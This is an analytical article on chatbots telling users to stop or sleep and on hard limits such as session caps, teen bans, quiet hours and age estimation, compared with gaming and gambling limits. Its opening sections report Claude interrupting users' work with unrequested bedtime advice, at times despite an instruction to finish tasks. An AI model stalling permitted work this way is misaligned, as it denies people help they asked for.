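Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research company, suggested the system prompt as a possible cause. Anthropic's published prompts offer limited support for this. The Opus 5 prompt doesn't mention sleep or breaks, and neither do the prompts in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and the November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). All three include an instruction to care about the person's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", which could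 encourage a remark about rest but doesn't readily explain why Claude would make one at 10 a.m.

Breunig found a closer match in the prompt for Claude Fable 5, released in June. It told Claude not to foster over-reliance, never to ask the person to keep talking, and to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. A model that applied these instructions too eagerly might start sending people away. But he compared only Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, so his comparison doesn't show whether the models behind the spring complaints had the same instructions. According to Willison, Opus 4.7's prompt told Claude to complete a task rather than stop partway. If any of the people interrupted in May were using 4.7, the model interrupted them despite a direct instruction to finish.

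Derikiants also suggested that Claude tries to end the chat when its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, is nearly full. If so, bedtime advice should appear only at the end of very long chats. That fits some complaints, but not the one from the user who got the advice in every chat. Derikiants offered no measurements and said a definite answer would need research by Anthropic.

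Some users suspected that the habit was deliberate, meant either to protect their well-being or to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely because Claude doesn't have data on how much a person has been using it. This argument isn't very strong, since Claude can detect that a conversation is long, and a company could train it to cut long conversations short. McAllister described the habit as something to fix, which is better evidence that Anthropic didn't intend it.

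### Reminders inserted into long chats

Anthropic also adds instructions during a conversation. According to its published prompts, the software appends a "long conversation reminder" to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions in long chats. Because the reminder's instructions are next to the newest message, they should lose less of their influence as the chat grows.

Details of the 2025 reminders come from weaker sources. Codependent AI, a blog written partly in the voice of a user's AI companion, dates them to that summer and says that either the length of a chat or an automated classifier could trigger one. Anthropic's prompts confirm that classifiers can trigger reminders of some kind, but don't specify a chat length. Users have posted what they say is the 2025 text, which tells Claude to avoid encouraging self-destructive behaviour and to leave out flattery and emojis.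 The part about well-being nearly matches Anthropic's published prompts. This makes the text plausible, but anyone could have copied that part from the prompts.

The user could see the assistant's manner change abruptly. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, writes that the reminder turned Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic, and argues that safety mechanisms should stay hidden. The complaint about tone is fair, since a person who has spent three hours on a novel with a friendly assistant will wonder what they did wrong. Keeping the assistant's manner consistent from the start would avoid this problem, but hiding the mechanism would not, because the tone would still change and the user would have even less idea why.

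The reminder could also have contributed to the sleep advice. It prompts a model to consider well-being when a conversation gets long, and "get some rest" is an obvious response. But the reminders apparently began in summer 2025, months before the wave of complaints, so they can't be the whole cause. No published evidence shows whether Claude had received a reminder in the chats people complained about.

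### Stopping at a natural end

An assistant can also make it easy to leave without telling the person to stop. It finishes the task, sums up the progress, saves what the person needs to resume, and doesn't add a new question. Suppose a woman is fixing a budget spreadsheet at 11:40 p.m. and Claude has just corrected the last broken formula. It could confirm that the totals match, list the two categories still to check, and end there. Many chatbots would offer to build a chart, and she would have to decline to stop working. A summary also lets her continue in a new chat the next day, without the long input that can weaken a model's safeguards.

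Anthropic's instructions partly follow this approach. Since April 2026, Anthropic has instructed Claude in its prompts to respect a user's wish to end the conversation and not to "try to elicit another turn", unlike companion chatbots that resist goodbyes. But this rule applies only after the user has signaled that they are ready to stop. The instruction that Breunig found in the Fable 5 prompt covered the whole conversation, and Anthropic removed it for Fable 5.1. Breunig would like to see the data behind the removal. He guesses that Anthropic removed the instruction because it caused abrupt endings or, less charitably, because it reduced use.

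Other changes in the Fable 5.1 prompt make another turn more likely. Claude may now spread an answer over several turns and mention that it has more to add. The prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 limit Claude to one question per reply, but the Fable 5.1 prompt does not. A reply that ends with an offer of more gives the user a reason to stay, though there are good reasons to prefer short answers.

The best evidence for stopping at natural endings comes from video games, where players feel less frustrated if they can pause or save their progress than if they have to quit in the middle of a quest. This doesn't show that natural endings make people stop sooner. No published trial appears to have compared chatbots that end their replies with an offer or a question with ones that don't.

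### What teenagers write about failing to stop

The comparison with games comes from Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*. The researchers searched Character.AI's Reddit forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit". They used GPT-4o mini to pick out posts that appeared to be by 13- to 17-year-olds, then checked these by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts. One researcher sorted the posts into themes and discussed the decisions with the team. For the questions about overuse, the themes followed a standard model of behavioural addiction, which includes conflict, withdrawal and relapse.

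The most common theme was frustration with their own use, in 60 posts, often because the writers could not stop. One teenager couldn't stay off the site for more than an hour. Another spent every school break on it and skipped classes, and a third counted 89 hours of screen time in a week. Fifteen posts described quitting and coming back. Several of these writers had deleted the app and reinstalled it, in one case whenever they felt low. (The researchers reworded the quotations so that nobody could trace them.)

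These numbers don't measure how common overuse is among teenagers, because the search terms selected people who were already worried. They are more useful for judging advice to stop. Many of these teenagers knew they should stop, and 36 posts asked other Reddit users how. A companion that told them to take a break would repeat what they had already told themselves. Those who used the app to cope with low moods would also get the suggestion when they least wanted to leave.

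Among the posts that explained why use had fallen, 18 mentioned new friends, partners or other activities, and 17 mentioned content filters that had made the app dull or annoying. Namvarpour and colleagues treat the filters as a warning against abrupt restrictions, since other teenagers wrote with grief about characters they had lost. That concern is reasonable, but the filters did lead some people to leave. Six posts described trying similar sites instead, so some people left Character.AI without giving up chatbots.

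The researchers used these posts to develop design principles for companion chatbots. The last principle is "ease of exit". Conversations should have natural closing points, where a user can complete a thought or reach a goal, and the app should save their state. The chatbot could mention the user's progress, or suggest seeing a friend or doing something small offline, but it should avoid blunt notifications and commands. The researchers also propose personal limits, usage tracking and optional support from other teenagers.

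Saving the state and closing a scene properly seem sensible and have no downside for the user. Suggestions in the companion's own voice are riskier. A teenager who is attached to a character may take its advice more seriously than a pop-up's, but a character that praises their progress and asks how they feel also gives them more reason to talk to it. The study did not test these designs, so it can't show which effect is larger.

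A much larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), followed in September 2026. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keyword filters and GPT-4o mini to reduce these to 5,608 that seemed relevant to teenagers. The model then extracted quotations, and software discarded any that did not appear word for word in the original post. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which the researchers grouped into 53 topics with the help of software that clusters similar passages. When they checked the age classifier on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The researchers did not verify the writers' ages.

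The posts described comfort and a place to rehearse relationships, as well as dependence and trouble at school. Users who knew that the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief towards it. For them, closing the app can feel like abandoning someone, and an assurance that the character will be there tomorrow might make it easier to leave but also strengthen the bond. The researchers ask for technical and emotional support for leaving, memory that users control, and histories they can take with them. The September study has the same lead author as the first, uses the same website and a similar classifier, and its filters also favoured posts about distress and overuse, so it does not independently confirm the first study.

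### What good advice would require

Claude's bedtime messages failed mainly because Claude had too little information about the people it was advising. More information could prevent many of these mistakes, but some of it is far more private than the rest.

| What the model would know | Mistake it could avoid | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Local time | Saying "good night" at 10 a.m. | Their time zone |
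| When they sent each message | Treating three mornings of work as one long night | A record of when they are active |
| Their plans | Sending a night-shift nurse to bed at the start of her shift | Their calendar, or a stated schedule |
| Earlier chats | Missing a month of sleepless nights spread over many chats | A lasting record of their habits |
| Health and mood | Telling a person with insomnia to just go to sleep | Sensitive details about themselves |

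The information in the first two rows would fix the most ridiculous errors and is easy to supply, since an app can read the local time from the user's device and a provider can record when each message arrives. Claude can already look up some of the rest. The November prompt for Opus 4.7 describes tools for finding a user's location, calendar and past conversations. However, these tools exist to answer requests, and a person who lets Claude read their calendar to schedule a dentist's appointment may not expect it to comment on their bedtime.

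According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, but since August 25 it has left out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user opts in. Someone who told Claude about their insomnia in May would have to mention it again or change a setting for Claude to take it into account. This default is sensible, even though it makes Claude's advice to stop worse. A note that someone sleeps badly and chats until 4 a.m. would help Claude time a suggestion to stop, but they might not want an employer or insurer to see it.

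More data would not settle everything, because Claude can't verify what users say about themselves. This limit is stated in the Fable 5.1 prompt, which instructs Claude to avoid claims about a user's mental state. Under that rule, Claude shouldn't say "you're exhausted," however late it is. "If it's late where you are, this is a good place to stop" requires no private information and is harmless at 10 a.m. Users can also supply the missing facts, for example by writing in their Claude preferences that they want to finish by midnight and would like no new suggestions after 11:30 p.m. Claude would then need to know only the current time, and its advice would be much less open to the charge of paternalism because the user had asked for it.

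A companion that remembers a teenager's exams, bad nights and quarrels could choose a better moment to suggest sleep, but the teenager would give up some privacy and find the companion harder to leave. The September study identifies a shared past as one of the things that make an AI relationship feel mutual, and memory creates that past.

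## Session caps, closed hours and bans for minors

Users can ignore a pop-up or a model's suggestion to sleep, but they can't continue past a hard limit. Chatbot providers have set hard limits on the number of messages, the minutes of use and the hours when the service is open. Adults mostly run into limits that exist for technical reasons or to save money. Limits meant to protect users from overuse apply almost entirely to minors, so they work only if the provider knows which users are minors.

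### Bing Chat's turn caps

In February 2023, Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group of testers. After a week, it reported in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. The chatbot sometimes could not tell its own answers from search results and the user's questions, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*.

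In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a cap of five chat turns per session and 50 per day. According to *Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day*, Bing displayed a message after the fifth turn saying it had reached its limit and asking the user to press "New topic". Pressing it cleared the old conversation from the model's input.

The session cap suited the problem of the model getting confused in long chats, because each new topic started with no accumulated text. It did little to limit time, since a user could have ten five-turn chats in a row. The daily cap is harder to explain, because an eleventh short chat should not confuse the model any more than the first ten did. Microsoft may also have wanted to save computing power.

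Microsoft justified the caps by saying that the vast majority of testers found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is one of the few that any provider has published on very long chats, but it covers only early testers of a search tool and doesn't show how long the chats lasted.

Testers asked for longer chats almost immediately. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, posted five days later, attributed the original caps to "a handful of cases" and announced a slight increase. Microsoft made bigger increases later as it improved the system, for example by tagging the text so the model could track who had written what.

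| When (2023) | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 |
| Later in February | 6 | 60 |
| March | 20 | 200 |
| June | 30 | 300 |

The June figures come from Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Microsoft applied the increase to old chats too, so people could continue conversations that had stopped at 20 turns. By then the company evidently trusted the model with the longer input. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the product's safety, calls the original problem "conversational drift" and presents the caps as one of several remedies the company was still evaluating. It does not mention users' well-being as a reason for the caps.

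### Message quotas

AI providers cap messages mainly because every reply takes computing power. Each account gets an allowance that refills on a schedule. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send it 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. Claude's allowance also refilled every five hours, and Anthropic added weekly caps for subscribers that month. Providers change these limits often.

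Some allowances count messages and others count the computing used. The model processes the whole conversation for each reply, so the hundredth message usually takes more computing than the first. An allowance based on computing therefore runs out after fewer messages in one long chat than in several short ones. This makes it similar to a limit on conversation length, and the text that accumulates in a long conversation can weaken safeguards.

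Usage quotas prevent overuse only by accident, since a limit designed for that purpose would not let the heaviest users pay for more. A programmer who asks Claude to check a large body of code can use up the allowance in an hour of productive work, while a lonely person who exchanges short messages all evening may never reach it. Someone who does reach it can upgrade, wait, accept a smaller model or open a different chatbot.

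Quotas create a natural experiment. Providers could check whether people who run out of messages at 11 p.m. come back when the allowance refills or stay away until morning. No provider appears to have published such an analysis.

### Character.AI: from two hours a day to none

Character.AI used a time cap as a step towards a ban. On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to "open-ended" chats with its characters by November 25, Fortune (2025) reported. In these chats, users can write anything and the character replies. Until the ban, the company limited minors to two hours a day of these chats and said it would lower the cap over time. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives the same November date. SiliconANGLE (2025) put under-18s at about 10% of the app's 20 million users.

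The first step affected some users much more than others. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers using the app for as long as seven hours a day. A two-hour cap would have cut that use by more than two-thirds. A teenager who chatted for 20 minutes after school would not have been affected until the cap fell below 20 minutes.

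The app stayed open to minors. Its main replacement for chat was Stories, described in TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. The user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices that determine the plot. Teenagers also kept the app's feed and its tools for making images and videos.

After November 2025, Character.AI limited what minors could do in the app more than how long they could stay. With Stories, a teenager can no longer confide in a character and get a personal reply, which is probably the part of the app most likely to create attachment, but this does not necessarily reduce time in the app. According to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, chief executive Karandeep Anand said the company hoped that minors would move to the new features, and described AI games, short videos and storytelling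 as its bet "to bring back under 18s if they do churn".

#### How young users reacted

Some teenagers were both angry and relieved. One wrote on the app's Reddit forum, "I'm so mad about the ban but also so happy", and hoped that their "addiction might be over finally". Dataconomy quotes this post and another by a minor who found the ban disappointing but justified, because people their age get addicted. Others grieved. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* describes a 13-year-old who regrets losing the memories she had with the bots and another teenager who reports crying for days. A third had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

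These quotations don't show how most of the 2 million felt, because reporters chose them and people with strong feelings are the most likely to post. But the relieved posts apparently came from people who wanted to stop and had not managed it alone. A hard limit can help such people when a reminder they can dismiss can't.

In Namvarpour and colleagues' September 2026 study of Reddit posts, some posters accepted that minors need protection from sexual content, but thought a restriction aimed at that risk should not also take away comfort and creative writing. They wanted narrower limits rather than a ban or free access. Stories partly meets this demand because it keeps the creative writing, but it drops most of the comfort.

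Character.AI tried to soften the change. According to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, it consulted teenagers through the nonprofit ConnectSafely, gave users time to download their chat histories and told them "We are deeply sorry". It also offered lists of other forums and mental health resources. A Berkeley bioethicist quoted in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* still feared for children who would suddenly lose their companions.

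The company does not appear to have reported what happened to minors' use after the ban. It may never do so, because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and was looking for a buyer, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

### Quiet Hours in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced *Quiet Hours* in September 2025 as part of its first parental controls (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*). A parent picks a start time and an end time, and the teenager can't use ChatGPT between them, however much they have used it that day. The setting doesn't limit total time, so a teenager with quiet hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. can still chat for six hours on a Saturday afternoon.

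According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, Quiet Hours are off by default and available only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, which requires one to invite and the other to accept. The parent can then set several blocks of time, such as school hours and the night. Under an earlier version of the instructions, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents could set only one block. Quiet Hours also block ChatGPT Work, which can run code and visit websites. Teenagers can see the settings but can't change the hours.

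However, they can unlink the account at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the teenager's settings. Quiet Hours almost certainly end at that point, though OpenAI doesn't say so in its instructions, because otherwise the teenager would have closed hours that no one could change. OpenAI confirms that unlinking removes a parent's block on another feature, Health. A parent who wants the controls back has to send a new invitation, and the teenager has to accept it.

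This makes Quiet Hours a soft limit that teenagers can override, though doing so alerts a parent. How well it works depends on how parents respond. A 14-year-old who expects to lose her phone will probably leave the accounts linked, while a 17-year-old whose parents ignore notifications can unlink at 11 p.m. and carry on. OpenAI could make the limit stricter by keeping the hours in force for a day after someone unlinks. That would prevent most late-night decisions to unlink and still let teenagers leave an arrangement they object to.

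Enforcement can also lag. OpenAI warns that some changes to settings take effect late or apply only to new conversations, although it does not name Quiet Hours as one of them. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the original parental controls with a simulated teenager's account and found delayed enforcement, weak age checks and other problems. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports the test but notes that it predates the current teen version and can't show how that version performs.

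OpenAI does not appear to have published how many families use Quiet Hours. The setting is off by default and needs two linked accounts, so it probably reaches a minority of families, mostly those where a parent is already paying attention.

### Time limits at Meta and Google

Parents who supervise a teenager's account can limit total time on a Meta app, including time spent talking to AI, to as little as 15 minutes a day, according to Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. On Instagram, parents can choose whether the app blocks the teenager when the time is up or only reminds them to close it. They have the same choice for sleeping hours.

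A time limit on the whole app doesn't separate chatbot use from other activity. A user with a 15-minute limit could spend all of it talking to Meta AI, or use it up on videos and have no time left to ask the chatbot about photosynthesis. In January 2026, Meta separately announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which offer companion-style chats, until a new version was ready, but keep its general assistant available to them.

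These limits also apply only if a parent turns on supervision. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reports that the number of supervised American teenagers more than doubled in a year, without giving the number. Supervision reached the separate Meta AI app in October 2026. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that parents can see the topics their teenager asked about over the past week and choose stricter content settings. It is less clear whether they can cap time in that app.

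A legal settlement will soon require Meta to limit American teenagers' use of its products by default. A federal judge entered the settlement on August 26, 2026, and Meta has six months to make the changes, according to PPC Land (2026). Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent will be able to lift either restriction. The limits will tighten to one hour a day and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other social media platforms agree to similar terms, according to the California Attorney General.

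ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) reports that the two hours cover Instagram and Facebook together, and that Meta will add up the time on different accounts when it detects that they belong to the same teenager. This makes a second account less useful for getting round the cap. The article also describes a large exception for direct messages, which don't count towards the two hours and stay available all night. It is unclear whether a chat with Meta AI counts as a direct message. If it does, a teenager who loses access to videos at midnight could still talk to a chatbot until morning, and the settlement might push some teenagers towards doing so.

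Parents can use Family Link, Google's parental control service, to turn Gemini off for a supervised child or to limit time on the child's Android device. The device limit has the same weakness as Meta's app limit, since it doesn't distinguish time with a chatbot from other time on the device. It also doesn't apply when the child uses a friend's laptop.

### How providers decide who is a minor

Protections for minors fail if the provider thinks the user is an adult. For years, the only check on most services was a birth date that users typed in. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, warns that users of Character.AI can easily enter a fake age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* makes the same criticism and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still got in.

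Providers have therefore added *age estimation*, in which software guesses a user's age from other information. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's system bases its guess on the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how old the account is. A user who asks for help with algebra at four every afternoon looks like a teenager but could be a maths tutor. Character.AI announced its own age model along with the ban, and adults it misjudges can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Meta puts people it suspects are teenagers into its protected accounts, even if they have given an adult birth date.

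OpenAI acknowledges that its system makes mistakes, but none of the three companies appears to have published error rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, the share reported for Character.AI, and the software correctly identifies 90% of the minors and 95% of the adults. It would miss 10 minors and put the other 90 in the teen version along with 45 adults, so a third of the people there would be adults. Classifying users as minors on weaker evidence would catch some of the missing 10, but it would also restrict more adults and ask more of them for proof of age.

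Adults mistaken for minors will correct the error much more often than minors mistaken for adults. An adult in ChatGPT's teen version notices the restrictions and can verify their age, though OpenAI says the account may take up to an hour to update. A 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult has no reason to complain, and her parents can't verify her age for her, according to OpenAI. If their accounts are linked, the company removes the parental controls when its system decides that she is 18, which presumably ends any Quiet Hours as well. It notifies the parents when this happens, so they learn of the mistake, but parents who never linked accounts probably won't.

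OpenAI said in 2025 that it would apply teen settings when its system was unsure of a user's age. That default is right if the restrictions are mild and adults can remove them quickly. The case for it is weaker with a ban like Character.AI's, because an adult misjudged as a minor loses the product's main feature until they prove their age. Some Reddit users in the September study also disliked age checks because of what they would have to reveal. But telling the chatbot one's age was not always enough to get protection. One user described a bot that continued using sexual language in a role play after the user had said they were underage.

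#### New accounts and other chatbots

A teenager facing Quiet Hours or a ban can open a new account with an adult birth date. The new account has no linked parent and no history, so the software has little evidence of the user's age. OpenAI could treat every new account as a teenager's until it has enough information, which would also place each new adult in the teen version for a while. Meta's plan to detect accounts that belong to the same person addresses the problem more directly, but requires the company to track people across accounts.

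Moving to another company's chatbot is even simpler, and no single provider can prevent it. Anand conceded that some of Character.AI's underage users might go to services, such as OpenAI's, that still allowed open-ended conversation. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) claims that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta wrote this while urging TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits, so it had a motive to exaggerate.

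The limited evidence on chatbots suggests that only some users switch to another site when a chatbot closes. In the earlier study of Character.AI's Reddit forum, only a few posts described trying similar sites. These posts are too few and too unrepresentative to show how much of their time users shift elsewhere. Governments have imposed much larger closures on online games, and researchers could compare players' hours before and after a curfew.

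## What limits and curfews changed in gambling, gaming and phone use

Governments and companies limited gambling, video games and phone use long before anyone limited chatbot sessions. South Korea's night-time gaming curfew changed children's habits by a few minutes at most. A much stricter limit in China seems to have cut teenagers' play substantially without improving their grades. In Britain, a forced one-hour break stopped many online gamblers for the rest of the day but not the next day. Limits that American adults set for themselves reduced their use of the most tempting phone apps by about a sixth.

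### South Korea's midnight shutdown

From November 2011, South Korean law required online game companies to shut out players under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The government wanted children to sleep more, at a time when many people saw game addiction as a growing social problem.

The longest follow-up is *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (2018), which uses a national survey of adolescents from 2011 to 2015. Its *difference-in-differences* design takes the change over time among about 142,000 students aged 15 or under, whom the law covered, and subtracts the change among about 102,000 older students, who were exempt. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as cheaper smartphones.

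By this measure, the law reduced younger students' internet use by 3.6 minutes a day in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013. In 2014 and 2015 the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, and the 2015 estimate was an increase of about two minutes. They found no change in sleep or internet addiction. The early declines were larger and lasted longer among girls, students with low grades and students who exercised little.

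Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, examined survey data from 2011 and 2012 only. They found that the law added 1.5 minutes of sleep and lowered the probability of internet addiction by 0.7 percentage points, but raised the probability of being a heavy internet user by 1.6 points. The longer study found that use fell in the same year. The estimates are small and change direction with the statistical method, so the true effect is probably close to zero.

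Both studies measured total internet use, so a boy who stopped playing at midnight and watched videos until one would show no change. They also averaged over all students, including the many who were already asleep by midnight. If 2% of students had been playing past midnight and each gained 75 minutes of sleep, the average gain would be 1.5 minutes. That is the gain Lee and colleagues found, yet the law would have worked for the students it was meant for. Neither study can rule this out, but nothing in the results suggests it.

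Besides the law's weak effects, the government gave other reasons for repealing it. *Korea to lift game curfew for children* (Bahk, 2021) reports that ministries noted the curfew did not cover mobile games, which many children had switched to, and that children now spent their time online mostly on videos and social media. The ministries also said the law could infringe on children's right to self-determination. A report by the National Assembly's research service, quoted in The Korea Times (2021), concluded that the curfew had seemed to affect playing time at first but had no long-term effect.

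The immediate trigger for the repeal was a dispute over Minecraft, a building game popular with children. Its owner, Microsoft, announced that it would apply the curfew to under-16s when it merged players' accounts, and young players protested, as Han (2021) reports in *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022... Only the 'Game Time Selection System' Remains*. The law ended on January 1, 2022. South Korea kept a second system, which lets parents of under-18s block games at hours they choose. It works much like ChatGPT's Quiet Hours, except that the law requires game companies with annual sales above 30 billion won to offer it.

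### China's playtime limits for minors

China limited how long minors could play as well as when. From November 2019, game companies had to limit under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players have to register with an official identity document, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

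Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, studied the 2019 rule using records of 7 billion hours of play rather than players' memories. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The team compared the 11 weeks before the rule with the 11 weeks after it, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of a week. The share of player profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Heavy play increased even more in several other countries, including Belgium and Sweden, over the same weeks, so the rule probably didn't cause the rise in China. The team found no fall after the stricter 2021 rule either.

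The result is weaker than the size of the data set suggests, because Unity's records contain no ages and the analysis could hardly have detected a fall in play among minors alone. The Chinese games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020, though their share may have been higher before the 2019 rule took effect. If their share was similar in Unity's data, total playing time would have fallen by just 6.4% even if every minor had stopped completely, and adults could have cancelled that out by playing about 7% more. The team had also decided in advance that an effect would have to double or halve the odds of heavy play to matter in practice. If minors made up 6.4% of heavy players too, a total stop would have lowered the odds by about 6%, far short of a halving.

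Unity's data also come mainly from games by small companies. Large companies such as Tencent reported that they complied, but small studios may not have checked players' identities. If teenagers moved from large companies' games to small companies' games, their play could fall across the market and still rise in these records. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. The data don't support that conclusion for minors, but they show that the rule did not reduce heavy gaming overall in this part of the market.

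Surveys that record people's ages, by contrast, show less gaming among minors after the 2021 rule. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) compared minors with young adults before and after the rule in a nationally representative survey, and found that gaming and total internet use both fell sharply among minors. An earlier version put the fall in internet use at 56 minutes a day. According to Wang, *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found a substantial drop in weekly smartphone gaming among rural adolescents.

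The freed time did not produce the benefits the government wanted. Wang found no detectable improvement in grades, no clear increase in study time and some signs of lower mental well-being. A mock college entrance exam taken by 19,203 students in Binzhou five months after the rule began also showed no robust effect.

Wang's analysis covers only people aged 16 to 19, not younger children, and includes fewer than a thousand of them in each survey round. Gaming and internet use are self-reported, and a 16-year-old may be reluctant to admit to playing after the government has banned it. The survey is still better evidence on minors than Unity's records because it separates the people the rule covered from those it didn't.

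The second rule was also stricter than the first. According to figures in Wang's earlier version, only 24% of minors played mobile games for more than 90 minutes on weekdays in 2019, so the first rule would not have restricted most of them even with perfect enforcement. The second rule banned play from Monday to Thursday, except on public holidays.

#### What the players did instead

In December 2021, Zhou, Liao and colleagues surveyed 430 Chinese students who had played games for at least two hours a day before the new rule (*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, 2024). When a game shut them out, 14% said they used a relative's identity and 3% said they rented someone else's account. Short videos were the most common substitute, at 59%, while 38% went out with family or friends and 36% played sports.

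The survey probably understates evasion, because students received it through their teachers and may not have wanted to admit using a relative's identity. Wang's earlier version mentions reports from parents and students that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts. The 59% figure doesn't show how much more short video students watched after the rule, since they ticked everything that applied and many of them presumably watched short videos before it too.

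App data, like the survey on substitution, show that some gaming time moved to other screen activities. In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang found that the 2021 rule reduced the use of gaming apps and increased the use of social media and e-books. But in a national survey, Wang also found that total internet use fell, so other online activities can't have replaced all of the lost gaming time.

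### Deposit limits, loss limits and forced breaks in gambling

Gambling limits can apply to money or time. A voluntary deposit limit lets gamblers cap how much they can pay into an account within a set period. In *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) cite several experiments and field studies in which limit-setting reduced later losses. They also cite a review by Delfabbro and King, who found that relatively few gamblers used voluntary limits and that the effect on spending was generally modest. Field studies of voluntary limits can overstate their effect because people who set limits have often already decided to gamble less.

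Norway's national gambling operator, Norsk Tipping, sets a mandatory cap of 10,000 kroner (about $1,000) a month on each customer's total online losses (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*). Every customer has a personal account, so the company can add up losses across bingo, slots and sports betting. Delfabbro and King considered the Norwegian results promising. Auer and Griffiths warn that such caps could send the riskiest gamblers to less regulated sites, where their losses would no longer appear in the operator's records.

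A loss limit does little about time. A bingo player who loses 50 kroner an hour could play for 200 hours in a month before reaching Norway's cap. Operators that want to interrupt long sessions use forced breaks, which close the games for a set period. Researchers have studied three such breaks with real customers:

| Setting | Break | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian gambling terminals, 7,190 players | 90 seconds after an hour of play | No change in the amount staked or the length of the next session | Higher spending over the next 24 hours |
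| Norsk Tipping's website, 23,234 players | 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes after an hour of play | Longer voluntary pauses after the 15-minute break | Most of the effect faded once everyone returned to 90 seconds |
| British online casinos, 2,021 players | 60 minutes after ten deposits in a day | Share who stopped depositing that day rose from 27% to 68% | No fall in gambling the next day |

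#### The Norwegian trial

The Norsk Tipping study is the strongest of the three because the researchers randomly assigned players to different breaks. For five weeks in spring 2020, customers who had gambled for about an hour without stopping saw a pop-up with a countdown and could not play until it ended. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) published the first results in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. After a 15-minute break, the median player waited more than six extra minutes before playing again, compared with less than two after the shorter breaks. Players did not bet less money when they returned.

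A 15-minute interruption therefore kept a typical player away for a little over 20 minutes. That is much longer than a 90-second break achieves, but the player still returned soon after it ended. Long breaks may work better because someone who has to wait 15 minutes is more likely to start doing something else. In the later analysis, players with longer breaks also clicked the pop-up's "logout" button more often.

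Everyone in the trial had a break of at least 90 seconds, so the trial compares long breaks with short ones and can't show how a short break compares with none. Norsk Tipping kept about 60% of players on the old version because it was worried about customer satisfaction. When the trial ended, players largely returned to their earlier behaviour, and the effect lasted mainly among those who had gone through many 15-minute breaks.

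#### The British break and the next day

Skillonnet, which runs the British casinos, introduced its break in August 2021. Auer and Griffiths compared the 27 days before with the 27 days after. The share of players who placed no further bet that day after their tenth deposit rose from 0.1% to 45%. This is a much larger effect than that of the dismissible pop-ups in slot games, which stopped about one player in a hundred.

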